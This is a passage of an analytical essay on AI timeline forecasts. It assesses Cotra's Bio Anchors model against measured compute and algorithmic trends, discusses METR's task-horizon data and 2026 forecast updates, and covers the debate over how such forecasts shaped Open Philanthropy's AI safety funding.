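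In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4%. All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

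They reached these dates in several ways. Simple extrapolations of research skill, uplift and the share of Anthropic's work that AI had automated gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model that matched METR's finding, the median was February 2027. None of the simple models they listed extrapolated METR's time horizons directly. Nineteen months after publishing *AI 2027*, they were treating task length as one input among several.

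The main weakness of the update is that it depends heavily on one uncertain estimate from one company. If the speedup were 1.3 instead of 2, the result would be much less surprising. The authors published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors, and could not yet explain why their model had been wrong.

Others who had worked on Bio Anchors and its successors read the report similarly. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) called the report a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating afterwards.

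Not every forecast from 2026 is so early. Kwa's simpler model, which METR published in February, put 99% automation of AI research at about 2032. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, before she joined METR, Cotra expected AI to beat the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. Both forecasts predate the Anthropic report. They also refer to different milestones, which partly explains the gap between them and the November forecasts.

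### Frequent checks, but no clear finish line

The main advantage of the newer methods is that forecasters can find out within months that they are wrong. Cotra's 2020 forecast contained few claims that anyone could test before TAI arrived, apart from its projections of chips, budgets and algorithms. Her 2026 forecast looked too low after six weeks, and she changed her mind.

But forecasting a date from a trend requires an endpoint. The endpoint in Bio Anchors, though doubtful, was the compute needed to train a transformative model. METR's data show when AI might complete month-long software tasks, but not whether that would transform the economy. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists extrapolating trends with no clear finish line as a common mistake.

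Cotra has questioned whether very long tasks are a meaningful category. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, but managers routinely divide a year-long software project into pieces that each take a few weeks. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and coordinate with one another, they might be able to make progress on projects of any size. Measured time horizons would then rise sharply. She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a project well requires understanding the whole.

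The tasks also differ from most jobs. In METR's original study, a program scored every attempt, no task involved working with others, and few tasks heavily penalized a single mistake. Models did worse on messier tasks, though they improved on them at a similar rate. When METR tested models on real problems from its own software, hired contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the models' results fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the models failed at it in about 30 attempts.

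An agent's time horizon also depends on the reliability required. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord explored the idea that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. Its 99% horizon would then be about one seventieth of its 50% horizon. An agent that completes week-long tasks half the time would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 35 minutes.

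The 2026 update tested work that requires more judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is easiest to use where a program can check the answer, so models may improve faster at coding than at choosing what to research.

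### Compute as a driver, and the decline of the anchors

These forecasts still depend on compute. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the training compute of leading models had grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, while time horizons had grown about 3,300-fold. They expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat, and better algorithms and AI's own help with research to offset part of the slowdown. Anyone who extends the trend by several years is therefore also forecasting chips, budgets and algorithms, even if the calculation contains only dates and task lengths.

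Forecasters have largely dropped the biological part of Cotra's model. In 2023 Epoch AI's reviewers ranked Bio Anchors first among models based on the details of AI. In 2025 METR cited it as related work, and GATE still took its compute requirement from Bio Anchors. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 methods rely on time horizons, uplift and revenue, and the methods it listed in November include no brain-based estimate. Cotra's own 2026 forecast started from METR's trend. These are only a few forecasts, but they include the most prominent ones and Cotra's own.

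## How the forecast's inputs compare with what happened

Nobody can check Cotra's anchors until someone builds transformative AI, but her model also projected several trends, and by 2026 there were six years of data on them. Alexander compared her projections with the data in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published that February. He found that most were close but that the one for algorithmic progress was badly wrong, and he thought this error was enough to make her forecast date about 20 years too late. His measured figures came from John Crox, who had updated Davidson's takeoff model in 2025 with data from Epoch AI.

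### Input by input

Cotra expected spending to rise very quickly until 2025 and more slowly after that, so the table covers two periods. Every figure is a yearly multiple, so 1.4 means growth of 40% a year. The figures for 2019–2025 follow from the start and end points of her projection for those years, AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP for $1 million and a 2025 training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for $1 billion.

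| Input | Cotra, 2019–2025 | Cotra, from 2025 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 3.2 | 1.4 | about 2.5 |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.35–1.6 |
| Length of training runs | no separate input | no separate input | part of physical compute |
| Physical training compute | 4.0 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.2–1.4 | 1.2–1.4 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 4.9–5.6 | 2.3–2.6 | 10.7 |

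Cotra's spending forecast was not far off up to 2025. In passages that Hadshar and her co-authors collected, she wrote that several companies could justify training runs of a few hundred million dollars with little more than promising research results. Epoch AI later put the cost of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, at about $400 million. Cotra based her slower growth rate from 2025 on a guess about 2040. The richest technology companies held around $100 billion in cash and might borrow 10–50% of their market value, so she expected one of them to be able to spend about $100 billion on training a transformative model by then. To reach that amount from $1 billion in 2025, spending would have to double roughly every two years. Epoch AI's November 2026 figures for the total compute spending of OpenAI and Anthropic do not yet show the slowdown.

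Her forecast of how fast the price of compute would fall was also close, but her starting price was too high. She had used the rental price of an ageing chip, and its successor, released just after the report, did two to three times as much computation per dollar. Large companies also paid two to three times less than she assumed, and developers learned to use about half of a chip's capacity instead of a third. Together these corrections multiply her starting figure for compute per dollar by 6 to 14. In 2022 she raised her figure for 2025 from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. That may be too high, since Epoch AI's 2023 timeline model still used 4 × 10¹⁷ for 2023.

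Cotra's spending input already accounts for the length of training runs, although Alexander lists length as something she ignored. The input is the cost of a run, and a run twice as long on the same chips costs about twice as much. Length needs to be counted separately only if spending is measured, as Alexander measures it, by the chips and data centres that companies buy.

Alexander's review incorrectly says that Cotra and Davidson had expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year. Cotra's inputs don't give that figure in either period, and Crox put the growth in Davidson's original model at about 2.5. Earlier in the review, Alexander gives 3.6 as the measured yearly growth of physical compute, a little below the 4.1-fold growth Epoch AI had reported in 2024. Multiplying it by 3.0 for algorithms gives roughly his 10.7 for effective compute. So Cotra's projection of effective compute was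 too low by a factor of about two a year up to 2025, and by about four a year after that, rather than the three implied by the mistaken figure.

The correction also changes how much of the error comes from each input. At the measured rates, effective compute grows by 3.4 doublings a year, compared with 1.4 from 2025 onward in Cotra's medium-horizon case. Algorithmic progress is still her largest error, but only narrowly, accounting for about 1.1 doublings of the difference, while physical compute accounts for about 0.9.

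### Why Cotra expected slower algorithms

Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She had two rough checks on that figure. Hernandez and Brown also reported that commercial software for a standard set of optimisation problems had doubled in speed about every 13 months for two decades, and Christiano told her that a 2013 study of six other fields was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. She did not examine the 2013 study closely, because most of it predated deep learning.

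She then adjusted towards slower progress, because researchers had no transformative model to tune their methods on and because such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in this step and that some readers would want to adjust the other way.

The image study accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall in the medium-horizon rate, and the adjustment to its result accounts for the rest. The study's 16-month halving time implies growth of 1.7-fold a year, far below the measured rate of 3.0, which is a halving every seven and a half months. Even Hobbhahn, whom Alexander credits with seeing in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra thought, assumed a halving every 1.3 to 1.6 years.

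Alexander's explanation is that the apparent speed of progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. By 2019 researchers had already found most of the easy ways to match AlexNet with less compute, while the most advanced models left much more room for improvement. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that some gains grow with scale partly fits this explanation. But their work also gives reason to doubt that 3.0 is the right figure to compare with Cotra's, because that figure includes the switch to transformers.

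Because of such doubts, Crox assumed only 1.5-fold yearly progress in his most conservative scenario. If that figure is closer to the truth, Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was almost right, and her main error was expecting spending to slow down.

### The crossing date, recalculated

The medium-horizon example started in 2025 with a gap of 26.2 doublings between affordable and required compute. At the measured rate of 3.4 doublings a year, the gap closes in under eight years, in 2032. At Cotra's rate of 1.4, it closes in late 2043.

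That calculation leaves out Cotra's two ceilings, which limit spending to 1% of GDP and, for this anchor, the total gain from algorithms to 1,000-fold. The ceilings barely mattered at her rates, but both take effect around 2031 at the measured rates. The table assumes that spending accounts for a factor of 2.5 in the measured growth in physical compute.

| Rates used from 2025 | Without the ceilings | With the ceilings |
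|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2043 | 2044 |
| Measured algorithmic progress only | 2035 | 2043 |
| Measured physical compute only | 2036 | 2043 |
| Both measured | 2032 | 2041 |

The 2041 date comes out as follows:

1. A 1,000-fold gain from algorithms lowers the requirement to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. That is 75,000 times what the 2025 budget buys, or 16.2 doublings.
2. Growing 3.6-fold a year, physical compute covers about 11.5 of those doublings by 2031, when spending reaches its ceiling.
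3. The other 4.7 have to come from cheaper chips and a larger economy, at just under half a doubling a year. They take another ten years.

Alexander wrote that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the model very close to the dates people now expect. For this anchor, that correction gives 2043 with Cotra's ceiling on the gain and 2035 without it. The ceiling looks too low. At threefold a year, the total gain since 2020 would have passed 1,000-fold during 2026, and METR's findings at Anthropic that autumn suggested progress was speeding up. But the ceiling is a separate input, so a reader in 2020 who guessed the right rate and kept the ceiling would still have got a late date.

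The starting assumptions matter less. Without ceilings, counting algorithmic gains from 2020 instead of 2025 moves the date from 2032 to 2030. If the largest training run of 2025 used 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 4 × 10²⁶, the date is about seven months later.

A rougher calculation gives a similar result. Alexander describes the distance to AGI as about 12 orders of magnitude, which from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP leads to 10³⁵. Starting from 2020, that takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, which gives 2042, and about 12 years at 10.7-fold, which gives 2032. The calculation leaves out the ceilings, the wide spread between the anchors and the 10% chance that all of them are too low. It also assumes constant growth, although budgets may run out and AI may begin to speed up its own development.

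### How Crox reached 2030

Alexander's best evidence that the model had the right structure is Crox's result. He writes that Davidson's model, with Epoch AI's numbers in place of the old ones, puts AGI in 2030, which "matches the current vibes". But Crox had changed more than the growth rates. Faster growth alone moved the date for full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034.

The rest came from a lower training requirement. Crox judged that AI systems of late 2024 could automate between 1% and 10% of the tasks in AI research, with 2.5% as a central value, and put their effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP. Under Davidson's assumptions, going from 2.5% to full automation takes a little over five orders of magnitude more effective compute, so Crox lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and both changes together moved it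 to late 2028. Crox's scenarios, which also let growth slow as training runs became more expensive, gave dates from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030.

The 2030 date is therefore weak evidence of whether Cotra estimated the requirement well. Crox had replaced the figure that Davidson took from Cotra's work with one 5,000 times smaller, based on a guess about existing AI systems instead of on the brain. Crox's calculation supports Cotra's method of comparing a requirement with affordable compute, but not the anchors.

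### Was only one number wrong?

A critic who answered Alexander on LessWrong objected mainly to the anchors, arguing that estimating how much compute AGI needs was the hard part of the forecast and that Cotra had no sound way to do it. The critic accepted that rough estimates work when each guess is off by a factor of two or so, because the errors partly cancel, but not when one of the guesses is unrelated to what it is supposed to measure. In the critic's example, the evolution anchor, nematode worms account for more than 90% of the computation, although nobody thinks the number of worms determines how hard it is to build AGI.

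In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander defends the forecast by arguing that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so the forecast barely changes if only the most plausible anchor is kept, a brain-sized model with a medium horizon (hours to days). He admits that this could be good luck. The anchors also cancel less closely than he suggests, since the medium-horizon anchor alone gives a median of 2044, eight years before the model's combined median. How well they cancel also depends on weights that Cotra chose by judgement, so it can't show that she chose the anchors well.

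He also rules out the short-horizon anchor because METR has found AI systems completing tasks that take people hours. Here he confuses METR's time horizon with Cotra's horizon length. A model that learned mostly from quick feedback and could then do hours of work would be evidence for that anchor.

The two sides also disagree about reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning and which use more computation on each answer. Alexander sees one bend in the trend, around 2024, and considers it too small to be the paradigm change that Yudkowsky predicted. The critic thought it was exactly that kind of change. By one estimate, GPT-5 took only two to three times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about 100 times as much as the one before. GPT-5 was still far more capable than GPT-4, and a forecast based on training compute alone would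 have missed much of that improvement.

One reader defended Cotra on this point, arguing that the boost may be a one-off. Long answers soon cost more than hiring a person, and reinforcement learning is much less efficient than ordinary training, so its early gains may owe a lot to how little of it developers had done before. Even so, part of the progress since 2024 came from a source that was not among Cotra's inputs. The measured 3.0 for algorithms also leaves out most of this progress, because Ho and colleagues did not count improvements that developers make after the main training run. If AGI does arrive around 2030, the corrected model will have given the right date partly for the wrong reasons.

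Alexander credits Yudkowsky with being right about the direction of the error. Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would come before 2050 either way, because if deep learning was going to take that long, researchers would find something faster first. Alexander thinks deep learning itself has succeeded early. A commenter on the review suggested that social pressure had determined a respectable date in advance, and that Cotra would have changed some other input if her figure for algorithms had been higher. Alexander replied that she had almost no other data on algorithms to choose from and had got most of the remaining inputs right. It is unclear from this exchange what she would have done, but her 2022 update showed that reasonable changes to the model could bring the median forward by ten years without any change to algorithmic progress.

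### TAI has not arrived, early or late

The claim that the forecast was 20 years too late compares it with other forecasts, not with the arrival of TAI. Cotra defined TAI by a tenfold rise in economic growth, and nothing like that has happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, just as most forecasters expected. Alexander himself says current estimates for TAI range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. If TAI arrived in the mid-2040s, Cotra's 2020 median would be only a few years too late.

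Cotra's date could still prove accurate if compute growth slows. Crox expected several limits to matter mostly after 2030. He put the limit on a single training run at about 10²⁹ FLOP from energy supply, 10³⁰ from training data and 10³¹ from moving data between chips. With Cotra's ceiling on algorithmic gains, the medium-horizon anchor needs 3 × 10³¹ FLOP of physical compute, which exceeds all three limits.

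The short-horizon anchor can be tested much sooner. Its median requirement was 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 methods. At the measured rates, and counting algorithmic gains since 2020, that much effective compute becomes affordable around the end of 2026. With her 100-fold ceiling for this anchor, the date is 2029. If economic growth has not sped up several years after that, there will be reason to think the true requirement is higher and to give dates in the 2040s more weight than they get now.

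The evidence currently favours earlier dates. Capabilities have advanced faster than nearly anyone forecast, and Cotra has since moved her own forecast earlier. The stronger criticism of the 2020 model is that it was too confident. It gave TAI by 2030 a probability of only about 8%, partly because it assumed fixed growth rates.

### Cotra beside other forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters in its tournament about three of the trends in Cotra's model. Their median forecasts for prices and spending were much less accurate than hers.

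| | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run, 2024–2025 | $1 billion | $35 million | about $400 million (GPT-4.5) |
| Spending doubles every | 2 years | 8.4 years | 9 months |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.5–2.3 years |

At the rate the superforecasters predicted, the largest training run would not have cost $400 million until the 2050s. The high end of their range for 2024 was $70 million. According to Hadshar and her co-authors, who compared the two sets of forecasts, some participants thought that training costs had been stuck near $10 million for years. Others expected technology companies to cut back, or a shortage of text to keep models small. Many of the chip-price forecasts relied on an outdated Wikipedia article, so they predicted prices for 2024 that were worse than buyers could already get.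 Several of the tournament's forecasts were already wrong by 2023, although participants had made them two years after Cotra made hers and for an earlier date.

With the superforecasters' median inputs, the median for TAI in Cotra's model moves from about 2050 to about 2090, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Even their most aggressive inputs imply a lower probability than Cotra's. Taking the rest of her model as given, they left a 3% chance that enough compute for TAI would be available by 2030, as *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060, but only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined more strictly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour.

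Cotra therefore did much better than people with excellent records on nearer-term events, at least on budgets and chips, but worse than some people who knew her model well. Kokotajlo and Hobbhahn had used her framework with different inputs, and their forecasts of 2032 and 2036 are closer than hers to what forecasters now expect.

Her error was also a common one. Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of progress up to October 2026 and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters and the public missed by the most, AI experts by less, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a small margin. Some of the misses were large:

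- In late 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.
- Most forecasters expected the length of task that AI completes with 80% reliability, on METR's measure, to reach three hours by the end of 2026. It did so in April.
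- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. They had reached $100 billion by July.

Todd was more optimistic than most, but his forecasts were still too low. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress then continued on the new trend. Cotra had made a similar choice about algorithms five years earlier. She started from measured rates of improvement and assumed that progress towards a transformative model would be slower.

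## Whether the report helped or misled AI safety strategy

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, posted on 20 December 2025, Yudkowsky asked effective altruists to correct his account of how forecasts like Cotra's had affected AI safety. He had been criticising the movement in private and wanted to give the people he blamed a chance to answer. He wrote that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists, particularly those in Oxford, had overestimated how long AI would take and underestimated the chance of catastrophe. He believed these views were badly reasoned and had been "in control of funding", and that their holders had promoted them publicly "at the expense of saner beliefs".

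His criticism covers the quality of Cotra's model, how Open Philanthropy used it, and how much authority it had with everyone else. These need separate judgments, because a funder can make good decisions even with a poor forecast, and a draft can be useful while readers trust it too much.

### Yudkowsky's evidence

Yudkowsky's example for dates was Cotra's median, which was 30 years away in 2020. As he remembered it, leaders who disagreed with her mostly expected AI even later. His example for catastrophe was Carlsmith's 2021 report, which put the risk at about 5%. He accused Carlsmith of a "Multiple Stage Fallacy", in which someone splits an outcome into many steps, gives each a modest probability, and multiplies them to get a small number.

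His direct evidence about funding was his memory of what Open Philanthropy staff had told him in person. He recalled them saying that Cotra and Carlsmith represented the organisation's view, and that a worldview like theirs would control his own institute's chances of funding. If the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wanted a grant, they told him, it should argue from roughly those premises. He did not name the staff or say when they told him this.

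He also said he would change his mind if shown that, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people who expected AI sooner or thought it more dangerous had controlled substantial grants, or Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He would not count internal debate or conceding a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. He excluded later opinions because ChatGPT had changed which beliefs lowered people's status.

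### Whether the forecast decided grants

A former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded, agreed with much of Yudkowsky's description in the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. The researcher recalled both the 30-year median and a 10% estimate of ruin, but thought these beliefs had made little difference to technical grants, because people nearly always prefer to work on early or dangerous scenarios, where they expect to have more influence.

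Yudkowsky suspected that grantees told Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear. The CHAI researcher remembered asking someone there for an opinion and getting no answer, because the person did not want grantees to adapt their views to the funder's. The researcher found this frustrating, and admitted that some grantees might have conformed anyway.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, went further, saying his sense was that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years and risks above 10%. He cited Karnofsky's 2016 post, which said that AI would probably still have been a focus area for Open Philanthropy without the chance of early AI, but a lower priority.

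Karnofsky's post is stronger evidence than anyone's memory because he wrote it at the time and said what depended on the forecast. It shows that the possibility of early AI affected priorities four years before Cotra's report. It does not meet Yudkowsky's test, since Karnofsky could act on a 10% chance without expecting early AI. Shlegeris's 30-year threshold is also easy to meet, because half the probability in Cotra's forecast fell before 2050. A funder who fully accepted the forecast could still have aimed nearly all its grants at that period.

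Cotra's account suggests that her forecast had little to do with the choice of individual grants. She told 80,000 Hours that most technical grant decisions between 2015 and 2022 had depended on whether someone was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. She had stayed away from grantmaking partly because Open Philanthropy had no detailed explanation of how each line of research would help prevent an AI takeover. She made her first grants only after FTX collapsed, when she approved about 50 in roughly six weeks. Her testimony is informed, but she was not on the grants team for most of that period. The forecast could also have affected how much money the programme had, even if it did not determine which projects were funded.

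The evidence about MIRI is weaker. One commenter recalled a write-up in which Open Philanthropy gave a range of $500,000 to $1.5 million for a grant to MIRI and explained that it chose the bottom because of the signal this would send. The same commenter had heard that academics called MIRI's staff cranks and warned Open Philanthropy against associating with them. If this is right, reputation may have limited MIRI's funding more than timelines did. That would weaken Yudkowsky's claim about Cotra's forecast but would fit his wider complaint that Open Philanthropy's opinions followed what respectable people would accept.

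His claim about catastrophe was weaker. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone confident that the odds of an AI takeover were under 10% or over 90%. Karnofsky later said he had held this view for most of the period in dispute. Shlegeris added that most people working on these grants had thought takeover more likely than Carlsmith did. Karnofsky ran the AI programme, so his statement is a counterexample, though he published it too late to show what guided grants in 2020.

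Yudkowsky also complained that Open Philanthropy's essay contest had rewarded arguments that advanced AI would arrive later and pose less risk, but the contest took place in 2023, after the cutoff he had set.

### Earlier dates among advisers and in Oxford

A reader asked Yudkowsky whom he meant by Oxford's effective altruists, and he gave MacAskill as an example. MacAskill accepted that his own timelines had been wrong but said he did not speak for Oxford. He recalled that in 2017 a couple of leading safety researchers had argued that AGI might be five years away, and that he had spent some time looking into the question. Many others, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, had expected it in 10 to 20 years. He had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast.

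In 2017, Toby Ord asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied risks to humanity's survival, to draw their probability curves for AGI's arrival without seeing one another's. According to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, the eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value is 2034, with or without the earliest and latest answers.

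Ord published these numbers in 2025, but they come from curves the participants had drawn eight years earlier, so the numbers are better evidence than a recollection. They contradict Yudkowsky's claim about dates for this group, which included many of the institute's well-known staff but not its director, Nick Bostrom. They don't show who controlled grants, and they aren't evidence against the charge about catastrophe, since Ord's published estimate of the existential risk from AI was 10%.

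MacAskill's impression of the funder's circle is less plausible for its leadership. Karnofsky's median forecast for AI was later than Cotra's, as Yudkowsky remembered. Karnofsky's advisers may well have expected AI earlier than he did.

### What a 2035 median would have changed

Without Bio Anchors, Open Philanthropy might not have expected AI any sooner. In 2016 it published a page reporting a survey of highly cited AI scientists, whose median date for a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2050. A more useful way to judge the effect of Cotra's error is to imagine that she had published the same report in 2020 with a median of 2035.

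Cotra (2021), in *AMA*, expected an earlier median to change Open Philanthropy's priorities, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose a funder must choose between work that helps only if TAI arrives by 2036 and work that helps only if it arrives later. If the probability of TAI by 2036 is p and the probability of later arrival is 1 − p, the early work is better only if it would do more than (1 − p) / p times as much good in its scenario as the later work would in its own.

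| Forecast | Chance of TAI by 2036 | How much more good early work must do |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's minimum, 2021 | 10% | 9 times |
| Cotra, 2020 | 15% | 5.7 times |
| Cotra, 2022 | 35% | 1.9 times |
| Median of about 2036 | 50% | no more |

On Cotra's 2020 numbers, Shlegeris and the CHAI researcher could justify concentrating on scenarios where transformative AI arrives within 16 years only if those scenarios were nearly six times as easy to influence as later ones. If the median were in the mid-2030s, being even slightly easier to influence would be enough. Much technical research helps in both cases, so it doesn't require choosing between them.

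Early scenarios may not offer such an advantage. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Forethought, a research group where MacAskill and Davidson work, compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The usual case for concentrating on the earliest date is that fewer people are preparing for it and an AI takeover is more likely. Forethought replies that later dates give people time to gather money, train researchers and understand the problem, and give society longer to deal with other dangers, such as a few people seizing power.

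Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may be able to achieve that larger cut in the 2027 case. Funders probably can't, because new projects need time before they can use large sums well. The group calls its note rough, and some of its estimates depend on conditions in 2026, such as China's position in AI.

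Forethought concludes that work to prevent AI takeover has the most influence if AI is 2 to 10 years away, and that funding is most effective towards the end of that range. For a funder in 2020, that would have meant planning for AI to arrive in about 2030. This would have been easier to justify for a funder whose median forecast was 2035 than for one whose median was 2050, but neither would have had reason to treat 2020 as an emergency.

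Cook and Corlouer's model supported faster spending even with a median of 2050, and an earlier median would have strengthened that case. But Open Philanthropy was short of good projects and of people to assess them. Cotra said in an interview that by the time she considered taking over the technical safety grants in 2023, everyone who had worked on them had left, some for FTX's foundation. Her forecast did not cause these departures, but an organisation that expected TAI in about 12 years would have had a strong reason not to leave that programme without a leader.

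Cirstea, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, called Open Philanthropy's 2024 plan to double its catastrophic-risk spending potentially "wildly conservative" for AI when median timelines were often under ten years. But the unspent money may still prove useful. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that more than 80% of the grant money goes to salaries, but that within a few years most of it might go to computing power for AI systems that do the same research. Saving would then have fewer drawbacks than it appeared to in 2020. Spending the money this way would work only if there were at least six months or so between AI that can do such research and AI that nobody can control. Cotra said the plan fails if that gap is only days or weeks.

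A 2035 median would not have ruled out building the field by recruiting students, since someone who was 17 in 2020 will be 32 in 2035, old enough to have a doctorate and several years of experience. But it would have reduced the benefit of recruits who later recruit others. Forethought puts the effective altruism community's past growth at 10–25% a year. Another 15 years at those rates would multiply its resources by 4 to 28, so a funder that wrongly expected TAI in 2050 rather than 2035 would have been counting on growth that came too late.

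Karnofsky recalled that many people with the shortest timelines had wanted Open Philanthropy to fund alignment research more aggressively and put less effort into policy. He thought this would have been a mistake, and Cotra's interview gives a reason to agree. She expects AI to be least able to help with work that will take years regardless, such as stockpiling protective equipment or getting governments used to the idea of a treaty on the pace of AI. An earlier median forecast is a reason to start such work sooner.

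Forecasting an earlier date publicly would also have given a reason to warn the public sooner, which was closer to what Yudkowsky wanted. The CHAI researcher did not remember many communications projects ready for funding in 2020. Yudkowsky thought that only ChatGPT had made people pay attention, and that nothing MIRI or Open Philanthropy tried had improved humanity's chances of survival. If he is right, an earlier public forecast date would have been more honest but might not have changed the outcome.

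Forecasters can lose credibility by predicting AGI too early. According to MacAskill, the researchers who argued in 2017 that AGI might be five years away were right about the importance of scaling but much too early. Yudkowsky thought the title *AI 2027* had sacrificed credibility for short-term attention. Kokotajlo replied that his team would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had objected beforehand. When the team moved its dates later, the press reported the change under headlines like the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. By November 2026 the same forecasters again expected AI to take over AI research in 2027, so the original scenario may prove more accurate than the headline suggested.

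Warning people that powerful AI may arrive soon can also do harm by encouraging them to build it. One commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* described a confidential 2018 talk by about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as advisers on AI or worked with closely. The speakers took short timelines seriously but would not say so publicly, because they feared that others would conclude AI was important and start working on it without believing it was dangerous.

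### How Karnofsky judges the decisions

Karnofsky now puts the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50%. He accepted that his old forecast might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was. He knew of very few people who had published similarly specific forecasts that looked more correct, and he said Kokotajlo had been closer to the truth in one of their exchanges.

But he did not think a poor forecast alone showed that the decisions were poor. He compared himself to a trader who works hard to decide whether to buy a stock and how to hedge, without estimating the full range of its future prices. When he oversaw the AI work between 2016 and 2022, he spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained. He also rejected the idea that Open Philanthropy should have measured its success by how much money it gave away.

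This is a plausible defence, though Karnofsky was judging his own record and did not publish the plans from those exercises. On the available evidence, Open Philanthropy used the forecast fairly well. It acted on the possibility of early AI when few institutions did, and an earlier median would probably have changed its staffing and public warnings more than its choice of causes. Most of the favourable testimony comes from people who made the decisions or worked for organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. Internal files showing that it rejected good proposals because it thought AI was far away would count against this verdict.

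### The model as a step for others

Yudkowsky could not see how anyone could build something sound on Cotra's model, but Kokotajlo said he had. He recalled replacing each number in her spreadsheet with one he thought more accurate and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why he did not admit that the intuition came first, if the same method could give either 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that using the model had changed his intuitions, although he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. Another commenter thought Kokotajlo's later models did not draw on Cotra's at all.

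Kokotajlo's memory that his early timelines drew on Cotra's work is reliable, because in 2021 he was already describing them as Cotra's with exceptions. The same exchange partly supports Yudkowsky, because two careful people used the method and got dates 20 years apart. The method can show them where they disagree, but it gives them little help in deciding who is right.

The CHAI researcher called Bio Anchors and its successors the worst way to predict timelines "except all those other approaches". The researcher thought the report predicted too late a date mainly because it left out the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which Davidson later added. The measured trends suggest that this omission was only part of the problem.

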